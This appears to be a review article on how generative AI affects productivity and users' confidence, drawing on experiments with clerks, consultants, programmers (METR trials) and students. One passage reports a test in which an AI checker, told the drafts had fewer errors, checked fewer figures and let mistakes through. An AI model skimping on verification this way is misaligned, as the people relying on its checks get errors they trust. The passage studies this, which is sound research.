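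Suppose a clerk needs 20 minutes to write a routine letter unaided. With a chatbot, the clerk spends 3 minutes writing the prompt, 1 minute waiting and 6 minutes checking the draft. Thirty percent of the drafts contain a mistake, and the clerk finds two-thirds of these. Each repair takes 10 minutes, which adds an average of 2 minutes per letter. The letter now takes 12 minutes on average, 40 percent less than without the chatbot. A letter about an unusual policy also takes 20 minutes unaided. With the chatbot, the clerk spends 5 minutes explaining the case, 1 minute waiting and 10 minutes checking the draft, and half the drafts need a 12-minute repair. This letter takes 22 minutes on average, 2 minutes longer than without the chatbot.

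Even if the drafts were perfect, the clerk would still spend 10 minutes prompting, waiting and checking, and so could at best write routine letters twice as fast. Claims about AI's speed often leave out this time. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of professional tasks, it said leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. The GDPval paper put the speedup from GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 1.12 to 1.39 times after including the time an expert would spend reviewing the output and redoing what failed. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, however good the output.

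*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, includes 67 answers about how they had lost time. Of these, 49 percent mentioned wrong or poor output, 24 percent mentioned trouble with set-up, outages, usage limits and the like, 21 percent mentioned prompting and steering, and 18 percent mentioned checking.

The time saved doesn't account for the mistakes that get through. In the example of the routine letter, the clerk misses a third of the mistakes, so 10 percent of the letters go out wrong. If the clerk makes a mistake in 4 percent of letters when working unaided, the chatbot saves 800 minutes per hundred letters but adds six wrong ones. The office gains only if a wrong letter takes less than about 133 minutes (800 ÷ 6) to fix. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost. Readers can judge a result by comparing this figure with the time it takes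 to fix a mistake in their own work.

Lijo's mathematical model predicts that a worker who trusts a chatbot too much will check less, and so will look faster while letting more mistakes through. Lijo tested this with an AI system as the checker. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their actual errors, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true error rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. People may behave differently. The mathematical model also predicts that better chatbots will mostly make work faster rather than more accurate, because a sensible worker checks a better chatbot less. Accuracy improves only once mistakes are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

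### Writing, customer support and consulting

Noy and Zhang (2023) ran one of the first large experiments with ChatGPT, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let a random subset use ChatGPT. This group took about 40 percent less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18 percent higher. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, report the same results as effect sizes of 0.83 standard deviations for time and 0.45 for quality.

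Most of the people who used ChatGPT submitted its text unedited, so it mainly replaced their effort, and they spent little time checking or correcting it. That works when the instructions contain everything the writer needs and nobody will act on the result. An office that sent out letters without checking them would find out only later how many contained errors.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, before ChatGPT's release. The agents received access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained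 30 to 34 percent. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. They already knew most of what the assistant could suggest, and may sometimes have accepted suggestions worse than their own answers.

In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced better work on tasks that suited the model. The researchers also included a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that the model handled badly. Consultants with AI were faster at this one too, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without AI.

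### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI can do some of what a colleague does. They randomly assigned 776 professionals at the household goods maker Procter & Gamble to work on real product development problems, either alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as teams without it. AI also supplied knowledge from outside people's own field. Without it, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced balanced proposals whatever their background. The experiment measured the quality of proposals, but a colleague may also help to get them accepted and carried out.

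Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with another person or with an AI agent, producing 11,024 ads in all. People working with AI made 50 percent more ads per worker, with better text but not better images. A pair of people would still make more ads in total than one person with AI. If the pair made 20 ads, or ten each, the person with AI would make 15. The ads made with AI were also more alike, a drawback that can't be seen by looking at one ad at a time.

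Studies within one company compare people the employer has already selected for similar skills. Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina to test whether AI also narrows the gap between people with more and less education. The less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further course. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria, and had to diagnose the problem from a short report and propose a solution. About half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

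Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. AI raised their scores by 0.834 and those of the less educated group by 1.242, so the gap shrank to:

0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.14

AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between less and more educated people, and less educated people with AI did better than more educated people without it. The effect on speed was much smaller. AI saved the less educated group about 1 minute out of 10.7, or 9 percent, and the more educated group 1.5 minutes out of 10.4, or 15 percent. The less educated group's time saving was not significant at the 5 percent level.

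The chat logs suggest that the assistant did much of the work. Among those who used it, 64 percent pasted its text into their answer in full, and this share was 10 percentage points higher among less educated people. People who asked for help with most parts of the task scored about equally well however long they spent on it. Participants also had little to explain in their prompts, because the researchers had loaded the report into the assistant beforehand. In most jobs, people have to find the relevant information themselves, and some of it may be known only to a colleague. About 13 percent of the control group seem to have used AI against the rules, so the true effect may be somewhat larger. An OpenAI model graded the answers, and two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand gave similar scores.

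Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested a tool that edits app designs in response to written prompts. They work for Figma, the company that makes the tool, though an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and 50 product managers tried to give a social media app a dark background, add an item to a menu and build a panel for comments. Half of each group could use the tool. Among people who finished the tasks, those with the tool took about 20 percent less time, averaged across the three tasks.

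The managers accounted for most of this gain. AI cut their total time by 35 percent, or nearly 23 minutes. For designers, one analysis found an estimated 17 percent reduction that was only just statistically significant, and another found a three-minute saving that could easily be due to chance. Designers clearly saved time only on the comment panel, the longest task.

These times leave out everyone who failed to finish. Only 56 percent of the managers completed the comment panel, and access to AI raised their chance of doing so by 38 percentage points. The managers who finished without AI were therefore probably quicker than average, which would make the measured time saving too small. The larger benefit was that many managers could do the task at all. Participants always had a picture of the finished design to copy, so the experiment does not cover deciding what to design.

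### Who gains most

In most of these studies, the least experienced or lowest-performing people gained most, and Cruces and colleagues list further cases. In the consulting experiment, performance improved by about 43 percent for consultants who had started in the lower half and 17 percent for those in the upper half. Three field experiments with 4,867 software developers found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent on average, and by more for less experienced developers. We should expect this pattern where people can submit the chatbot's answer nearly unchanged, because a novice and an expert who submit the same draft get the same mark, and the novice would have scored lower without it.

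Other studies have found that AI helps stronger performers more. When researchers gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, revenue and profit did not change significantly on average, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. A study of more than 160,000 software developers found gains mostly among experienced developers. In a university debating competition, stronger debaters gained more. A business owner has to decide what to ask the AI, which advice suits the business and how to act on it, and someone with good judgement will do that better.

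In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) argue that the skill that matters is using AI itself, which means writing precise prompts, then checking and refining the answers. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group then scored 56 percent on an exam and the other group 48 percent, an effect size of about 0.3. Students who were more skilled at using AI gained more from ChatGPT, but grades and prior knowledge made no significant difference to the gain.

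Several things weaken this result. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine from the group with it, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the exam. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured skill in using AI, first listing it among students' self-ratings and later saying that the researchers inferred it from behaviour. The exam measured learning rather than output, and because it was about language models, students who were good at using them may have had an advantage that would disappear in another subject.

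Anand and Idan also gave some beginners a plan of the topics to study. This group scored 45 percent on average, compared with 38 percent for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and their scores varied less. The difference in averages fell just short of statistical significance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. If the plan's benefit holds up, a company could cheaply reduce differences in performance between its employees by telling them what to ask about and in what order.

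Skill with AI also mattered in a study of four engineers who program industrial robots. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, watched them work with and without a coding agent on two days, eight weeks apart. The agent made the engineers more productive only when they needed a lot of repetitive code. Their success depended more on experience with AI than on experience with robots. Their results with the agent improved by the second day, but the researchers had also changed its setup, so practice may explain only part of the improvement. For confidentiality, the agent ran on a model that the company could host itself, which was weaker than the best available in 2026.

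### METR's trials with programmers

The best-known study to find a slowdown is METR's first trial, in which tasks took 19 percent longer with AI tools from early 2025 (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). The programmers knew their projects well, so the AI had little knowledge to add, and they still had to write prompts and check the output.

Lijo reanalysed the data and reproduced the slowdown, but found that it was 19 percent by one averaging method and 24 percent by another. Each task was done only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. AI could have saved time on as few as 3 percent of the tasks or as many as 82 percent.

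*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's second trial, with tools from late 2025, was harder to run because coding agents had become popular. Ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI. The new ones took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. The intervals for both groups include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

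Both estimates are probably too low because some programmers stayed out of the trial and participants kept some tasks out of it. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, cutting the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25 percent. If the programmer keeps four of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, only six tasks remain. AI cuts their total from 12 hours to 11, and the researchers measure a saving of 8 percent.

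The trial also had problems after the tasks were assigned. METR found that some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. In some cases, the quality of the code or its documentation also differed between the two conditions, so the times were not for quite the same work.

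Some of this bias may already have affected the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they did not want to risk having to do important or daunting tasks without AI. The slowdown may therefore have been somewhat smaller across all their work.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of the bias in the second trial's data. TFD estimated that AI made programmers 6 percent faster overall, but 12 percent faster on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that including the tasks programmers withheld would have raised the estimate. It doesn't show by how much, because AI may have helped most on the withheld tasks.

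METR is considering other designs. One is to decide for each programmer, rather than for each task, whether AI is allowed. Programmers could then no longer hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but even more of them might refuse to take part. More people might accept the rules if trials were shorter and paid more.

### What people believe and what researchers measure

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and founders. The median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Estimates of speed can exceed estimates of value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered to do. For example, a researcher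 might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needs it.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer. METR's own staff, who knew how far people had misjudged AI in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had given especially high estimates of the value AI added. It could see the finished work of two of them, and it concluded that both had exaggerated.

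To compare these results, the table applies each average to a hypothetical task that takes 100 minutes without AI and shows how long it would take with AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: programmers' forecast | 76 | |
| First trial: programmers' belief afterward | 80 | |
| First trial: measured | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Second trial: measured, returning programmers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
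| Second trial: measured, new programmers | 96 | 85 to 109 |
| 2026 survey: median belief about speed | 33 | |

In the first trial, the gap between belief and measurement was 119 − 80 = 39 minutes. The programmers may not have noticed how long they spent with AI, or they may have overestimated how long the task would have taken without it. Someone who knew that a task had taken 119 minutes with AI would have to assume that it would have taken 149 without AI to believe in a 20 percent saving.

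We can't correct the survey's figure of 33 minutes by adding the same 39 minutes, because the survey covered different people, newer tools and a wider range of work. The error may have shrunk as the tools improved, or grown as people handed over tasks they no longer have experience doing themselves.

The same difference appears across the research on coding assistants. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* covers 45 papers, 27 of which set out to study productivity. These 27 contain 167 results, of which 63 percent are positive, 10 percent negative and 23 percent neutral. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71 percent are positive, compared with 55 percent of those based on objective measures. The positive share is 81 percent where researchers only described a tendency and 54 percent where they ran a statistical test. Many results come from the same papers, so they aren't 167 independent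 pieces of evidence. Even so, surveys alone would give too favourable a picture.

According to the review, these studies are hard to combine into one number because they measure productivity and related outcomes in 187 ways, and a typical study uses only about five. Only 15 of the 27 productivity papers discuss how factors such as experience or task difficulty affected their results. In those that do, harder tasks tend to go with smaller gains.

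### From faster tasks to more output

A real gain on one task may barely increase a company's output. Suppose the clerks in the insurance office write 100 letters a day, and a supervisor who has to approve each one can check 110. If a chatbot lets the clerks write 150, only 110 go out. If the new letters also contain more mistakes, the supervisor may manage only 90, fewer than the 100 the office sent before.

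*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared software companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million records of work, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Both simpler assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise by as much. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check each other's changes. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

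*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites similar figures from the analytics company Faros AI. Among 22,000 developers, the gains to individuals persisted until at least May 2026, but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than the gains. The data are observational, so other changes in the same period may have contributed.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted coding agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) than they otherwise would have. Merged pull requests are a better measure of output than lines of code because colleagues have approved them, but the researchers point out that merging a change is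 not the same as delivering value. The engineers also chose for themselves whether to use the agents, and those who had already been submitting more code were more likely to try them.

The most recent large randomised trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), covers research rather than software. The trial recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them access to Claude Code, the company's own agent, for two months from March 2026. Over six months, this group started 14 percent more data-based projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. They used AI more for preparing data (34 percent compared with 25), analysis (42 compared with 35) and testing whether results held up (39 compared with 28).

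Six months may be too short to show an effect, since a paper in social science can take years. The differences in AI use were also modest, partly because many people in the control group used AI anyway, which makes any effect harder to detect. The trial excluded everyone who had already taken up coding agents, who may gain the most from them. Anthropic followed about 250 of these early adopters and found that they produced more research than people who had not adopted agents, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

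The effect on a whole economy is smaller still, because many tasks do not involve AI. Suppose AI saves 20 percent of the time on tasks that make up a quarter of all work, and half the workers who do these tasks use it. The total saving is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent of working time. Output rises by that much only if people use the saved time for equally valuable work. They may instead work less, wait for a colleague's approval or do unneeded work.

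## Effects on people's confidence in their own ability

Finishing letters faster with a chatbot might raise a clerk's self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability, or lower it if the clerk credits the chatbot with the work. People who doubt their ability tend to put in less effort and give up sooner. *If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (Kobiella, Flores López et al., 2024) summarises the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory, which holds that self-efficacy comes mainly from mastery experiences, in which people succeed at something themselves.

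### How help can raise or lower self-efficacy

*Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* argues that AI raises people's confidence in their ability to produce new ideas, because they succeed more often and see good solutions to problems they could not have solved before. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* argues that AI lowers people's confidence in their own ability, because they have fewer chances to succeed themselves when it takes over important tasks. Both arguments rely on Bandura's idea that people gain confidence through mastery, so they disagree about whether people count a success with AI as their own. This probably depends on how much of the work they did.

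Kobiella and colleagues asked 21 young professionals to keep a diary of their ChatGPT use for two weeks. Some felt they had accomplished more, because they produced more ideas or enjoyed using the tool efficiently. Others felt they had accomplished less, because the text didn't feel like their own or the work had become too easy. Many thought ChatGPT's writing was mediocre and edited it, which gave them a sense of accomplishment. People may therefore feel less accomplished as chatbots produce drafts that need less editing.

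### Confidence with a chatbot, confidence without it, and ability

Suppose a clerk used to answer seven complaints in ten correctly. After a year with a chatbot, the clerk expects to get nine right with it and five without it, but could still get seven right alone. The clerk has become less confident about working alone, with no loss of ability. A colleague might have the opposite problem, still expecting to get seven right alone but managing only five for lack of practice. Researchers would have to test the colleague without the chatbot to detect this loss, because a questionnaire would record only what the colleague expects.

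Questionnaires also differ in the kind of confidence they measure. *A study of the impact of AI-employee collaboration on employee innovation behavior* distinguishes confidence in operating AI from general confidence in getting tasks done, and suggests that success with AI may increase both. But general confidence may be too broad to change after a few conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalised chatbots with an ordinary one over five sessions and found differences in general confidence of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Everyone in that comparison used a chatbot, so it can't show how using one affects confidence compared with not using one.

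*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who had access to a chatbot in one game felt more successful in later games without it, though they did not play detectably better. Participants played the last moves of a game of Othello, in which two players compete to cover a 64-square board with their discs. In the first game, 111 people could consult a chatbot with access to the best move, and 100 played without one. The chatbot group finished with 27 discs on average and the other group with 22. Everyone then played two more games alone. The chatbot group averaged 0.25 more discs than the other group in these games (confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more), but rated their success higher, with an effect size of 0.32. People were rating games they had just finished, so the ratings are only a rough guide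 to how confident they would be about the next one.

### Copying a chatbot's text or refining a draft

In a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Lee, Yin and colleagues asked specifically about confidence in working without AI. The beSpacific blog post *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* reproduces the paper's abstract. An announcement from Penn State, Yin's university, titled *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, describes the design and the size of the effects.

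The preregistered experiment included 269 professionals in human resources, communications and management. Each participant did a writing task typical of their occupation, either without AI, by copying a chatbot's text, or by writing a draft and refining it with AI. They answered questions about self-efficacy, how meaningful the work felt and how much the text felt like their own. Everyone then did a second writing task without AI and answered the same questions.

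After the first task, people who had copied the AI's output rated their self-efficacy and the meaning of their work nearly 10 percent lower than people who had written without AI, and their sense of ownership nearly 20 percent lower. But they enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29 percent. People who had drafted before using AI gave about the same ratings as those who had written without it.

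The losses in self-efficacy and meaning lasted into the second task. The abstract doesn't mention a lasting loss of ownership, which is unsurprising because everyone wrote the second text themselves. The extra enjoyment and satisfaction disappeared, and people who had copied were 21 percent less satisfied with their work than those who had written both texts alone.

Penn State gives these effects as percentages, which are hard to compare with results from other studies. If the average self-efficacy rating were 5 out of 7, a 10 percent loss would be half a point. That would be a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation were 1 point, and an effect of 0.33 if it were 1.5 points.

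The comparison also does not show how the difference arose. People who wrote the first text alone had a mastery experience, which may have raised their confidence, while those who copied had none. Copying could therefore have lowered people's confidence, or they may only have missed a chance to build it. The same problem affects the second task, because by then one group had written two texts and the other only one. The announcement suggests that returning to work without AI may not easily undo the losses, but the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so writing a few more letters might have undone them.

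The result for people who drafted first is encouraging but less certain. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 90 people, which gives about a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect size of 0.2. Most real use also falls between copying everything and writing a full draft first. *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* reports an experiment in which people wrote 78 percent of the text themselves when their use of AI was limited and 56 percent when it was unrestricted.

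In a follow-up study, Lee and colleagues surveyed 270 people about AI use in their real work, including tasks other than writing, and found a similar pattern. These people had chosen how to use AI, so those who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to copy its output. In *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster on 408 people, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026) also found that AI use reduced people's sense of meaning and ownership, though less among those satisfied with their jobs.

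### What people do when they lose the chatbot

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April 2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues measured performance rather than confidence. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In the first experiment, people solved 12 problems with fractions, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. The assistant ran on GPT-5 and already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". They then lost access to the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

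People could skip any problem, and neither wrong answers nor skipping affected their pay. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

The first experiment had a serious flaw. To exclude people who could not do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass by asking it for answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group kept most of its weakest members while the control group lost them.

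In the second experiment, all participants first solved three easy problems without AI. The researchers used these problems to decide whom to exclude, and they excluded similar shares of both groups. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the other group lost the AI assistant. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test.

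| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / control | Effect size (95% interval) | Skipped: after AI / control | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 (−0.69 to −0.22) | 20% / 11% | 0.27 (0.04 to 0.51) |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 (−0.36 to −0.03) | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) | 8% / 1% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

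The second experiment is the largest and avoids the flaw, so its estimate of 0.20 is the better one for fractions. The evidence that people solved fewer problems after losing AI is fairly strong, because the result held in all three experiments. The evidence that they gave up more often is weaker, because it rests mainly on the reading experiment. The difference in the second experiment was not significant. Skipped problems count as unsolved, but even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, in each experiment the skipping would explain only about half of the gap in problems solved.

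In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent had asked for hints or explanations, and 12 percent had not used the assistant. Working without the assistant, these groups solved 65, 76 and 89 percent of the problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group. People who had not used the assistant had done the same work as the control group but scored 12 points higher, so they were probably better at fractions to begin with. The three easy problems at the start had not revealed this, and may also have missed differences between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. The gap between those two groups may therefore not be due to how they used the assistant.

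Liu and colleagues point out that they studied only brief use of an AI assistant that gave complete answers on demand, and tested people immediately afterward. They don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or grows with daily use. The experiments also can't distinguish a loss of ability from missed practice. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, seeing the right answer after each mistake, while many people with AI had hardly practised.

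The researchers also did not measure self-efficacy. They suggest that people who never struggle with a task don't find out what they can do, and that quick answers change how long people think a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. People can also put in less effort without using AI at all. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 3,628 people to judge slogans for a health campaign. Those told that AI had written the slogans were 3.4 percentage points less likely to add one of their own than those told that a professional had written the same slogans.

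Other studies also find that the way people use AI matters, but they differ on whether losing it always does harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted GPT-4 raised scores during maths practice by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that guided students instead of giving answers largely avoided the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). In the Argentine experiment with business problems, Cruces and colleagues found no harm when they took the assistant away and tested people. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The test questions were about the problem people had just worked on, whereas Liu and colleagues set new ones.

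Among people who asked the Argentine assistant for a lot of help, those who spent more time on the task did no better on it than those who spent less, but scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions. Similarly, Othello players who explained their own thinking in at least 40 percent of their messages later beat people who never had AI by 1.8 discs. One player who asked only where to move narrowly won with the chatbot but averaged 24 discs without it. Another, who asked about general principles, lost badly with the chatbot but then played without it and tied for the best score in the study. People in both studies chose how to use the assistant, so those who engaged more may simply have been more motivated.

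### Less confident students and chatbot use

Confidence may also affect how much people use a chatbot. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, October 2026) studied 153 students on a university course in mathematical proof. The students had two tools based on OpenAI models from 2024. One was a chatbot that answered questions and was supposed to give hints rather than full solutions, though students could press it for more. The other commented on a proof only after the student had written one.

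The researchers randomly gave 75 students access to the AI tools one exam earlier than the other 78. While only the early group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher (interval 0.17 to 4.94). On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower (interval 5.60 lower to 0.66 higher), so there was no detectable gain in what students could do alone.

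Once everyone had access, less confident students used the chatbot more. Chen and colleagues had measured self-efficacy after the first exam on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements such as "I expect to do very well in this class." Among students with the same score on the previous exam, those who were one point more confident sent 39 percent fewer messages. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam (interval 0.4 to 5.7).

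The researchers combined these results in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. A student one point less confident sent about 20.6 more messages, and each message went with a score 0.0302 points lower:

20.6 × 0.0302 = 0.62 exam points

This is small compared with the 4.18 points associated with a one-point difference in confidence among students with the same chatbot use and previous exam score. The calculation also assumes that the messages caused the lower scores. A student who fell behind between the two exams might have sent more messages and done worse whether or not the chatbot did any harm.

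Less confident students also used the tool that commented on their proofs more, but using it was not associated with lower scores. This is some evidence against the explanation that chatbot use was only a sign that students were struggling, since we might then expect the same pattern for both tools. Chen and colleagues think students used the chatbot to avoid reasoning for themselves, and they recommend tools that require students to make an attempt first.

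The researchers measured self-efficacy only once, so the study can't show whether the chatbot changed it. One student said in an interview that checking a finished solution made them confident that it was correct, but "not entirely" confident with new problems.

### Why studies of self-efficacy disagree

Some experiments found that self-efficacy rose with a chatbot and others that it fell or stayed the same.

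| Study | What the question was about | How people used the chatbot | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | How skilled or effective they felt during the task | Mostly submitted its text with few changes | 453 | 0.19 standard deviations higher (−0.01 to 0.39) |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Particular software skills | As they liked | 22 | No significant change |
| Lee and colleagues | Confidence without AI | Copied its text | 269 in three groups | Nearly 10% lower |
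| Lee and colleagues | Confidence without AI | Refined their own draft | 269 in three groups | No meaningful difference |

The experiment with software students was too small to reliably detect a rise or fall of the size the others found, which explains its result. But sample size doesn't explain why the two larger experiments point in opposite directions. Noy and Zhang's interval rules out more than a tiny fall on the question they asked, though it leaves some doubt about whether there was a rise. In their working paper, they say that ChatGPT increased self-efficacy, while Kobiella and colleagues cite the work as showing no influence.

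Passive use can't be the whole explanation either, because most people with ChatGPT in Noy and Zhang's experiment also used it passively, yet they felt slightly more effective. But they had chosen to use the chatbot, which may feel different from being told to copy.

Which question participants were asked seems to matter most. A clerk who has just written an excellent letter with a chatbot can feel effective and still doubt that they could write the next one alone. When the two studies asked similar questions about enjoyment, both found that people enjoyed the task more with a chatbot. A direct test would randomly assign people to copy the chatbot's text or write their own draft first, then ask everyone how effective they felt and whether they could do the task alone.

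The dates may also matter, because in early 2023, 68 percent of the people whom Noy and Zhang gave access to ChatGPT had never used it. Some of the rise may have come from discovering a powerful new tool, whereas regular users who work without AI now lose a tool they are used to. In a small pilot study, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), participants reported anxiety when the researchers reduced the AI's help, and self-efficacy in the group without AI varied with how much people normally used it.

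### Whether this matters if the chatbot stays available

On one view, an insurance clerk who has lost confidence in writing letters without a chatbot may be judging their ability correctly and be no worse off, provided the chatbot is always available. The office needs good letters and may not care whether its clerks could write them alone, just as people rely on calculators and satellite navigation without worrying much about what they could do without them. Relying on AI can also help people learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, distinguishes using AI from giving up one's own reasoning, and notes that help can support understanding when it doesn't let people bypass the task.

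An AI tool can get worse while remaining available, and people may keep following its advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose moves with an AI's advice, and the researchers then lowered the quality of that advice. The share of good moves fell from 70 percent to 21 percent over the next five rounds and recovered only to 33 percent in the five after that. People's first choices, which they made before seeing the advice, were about as good as before, so they still had the ability but followed bad advice instead of using it. People who have lost confidence in their own ability might be especially likely to do this, though the experiment did not test that.

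The comparison with calculators also holds only if nobody needs the skill for anything else. A clerk who approves a chatbot's letters must be able to recognise a wrong one. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that although a calculator can add fractions, students who don't understand fractions will struggle with algebra.

Evidence on longer use is still indirect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that their homework scores rose and their exam scores fell after they started using AI. It also cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of these examinations before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and in 22.4 percent afterward. That system analyses images rather than holding a conversation, and other changes during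 the period may have contributed to the fall.

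## What frustrates users, and how they react

In the experiment with software students, participants rated their frustration once, at the end of the session, so the ratings don't show when it arose or how they responded. Martinez Montes and Khojah (2025), in *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering*, define frustration as what people feel when something keeps them from getting what they expected. By this definition, a failure frustrates only people who expected better. These users usually try to fix the failure first, and if that doesn't work, they may work around it, get angry or give up. For example, a customer might expect to cancel an insurance policy in two minutes, but the chatbot explains how to renew it instead. The customer rephrases the request twice, then angrily phones the office.

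### What people expect before they start

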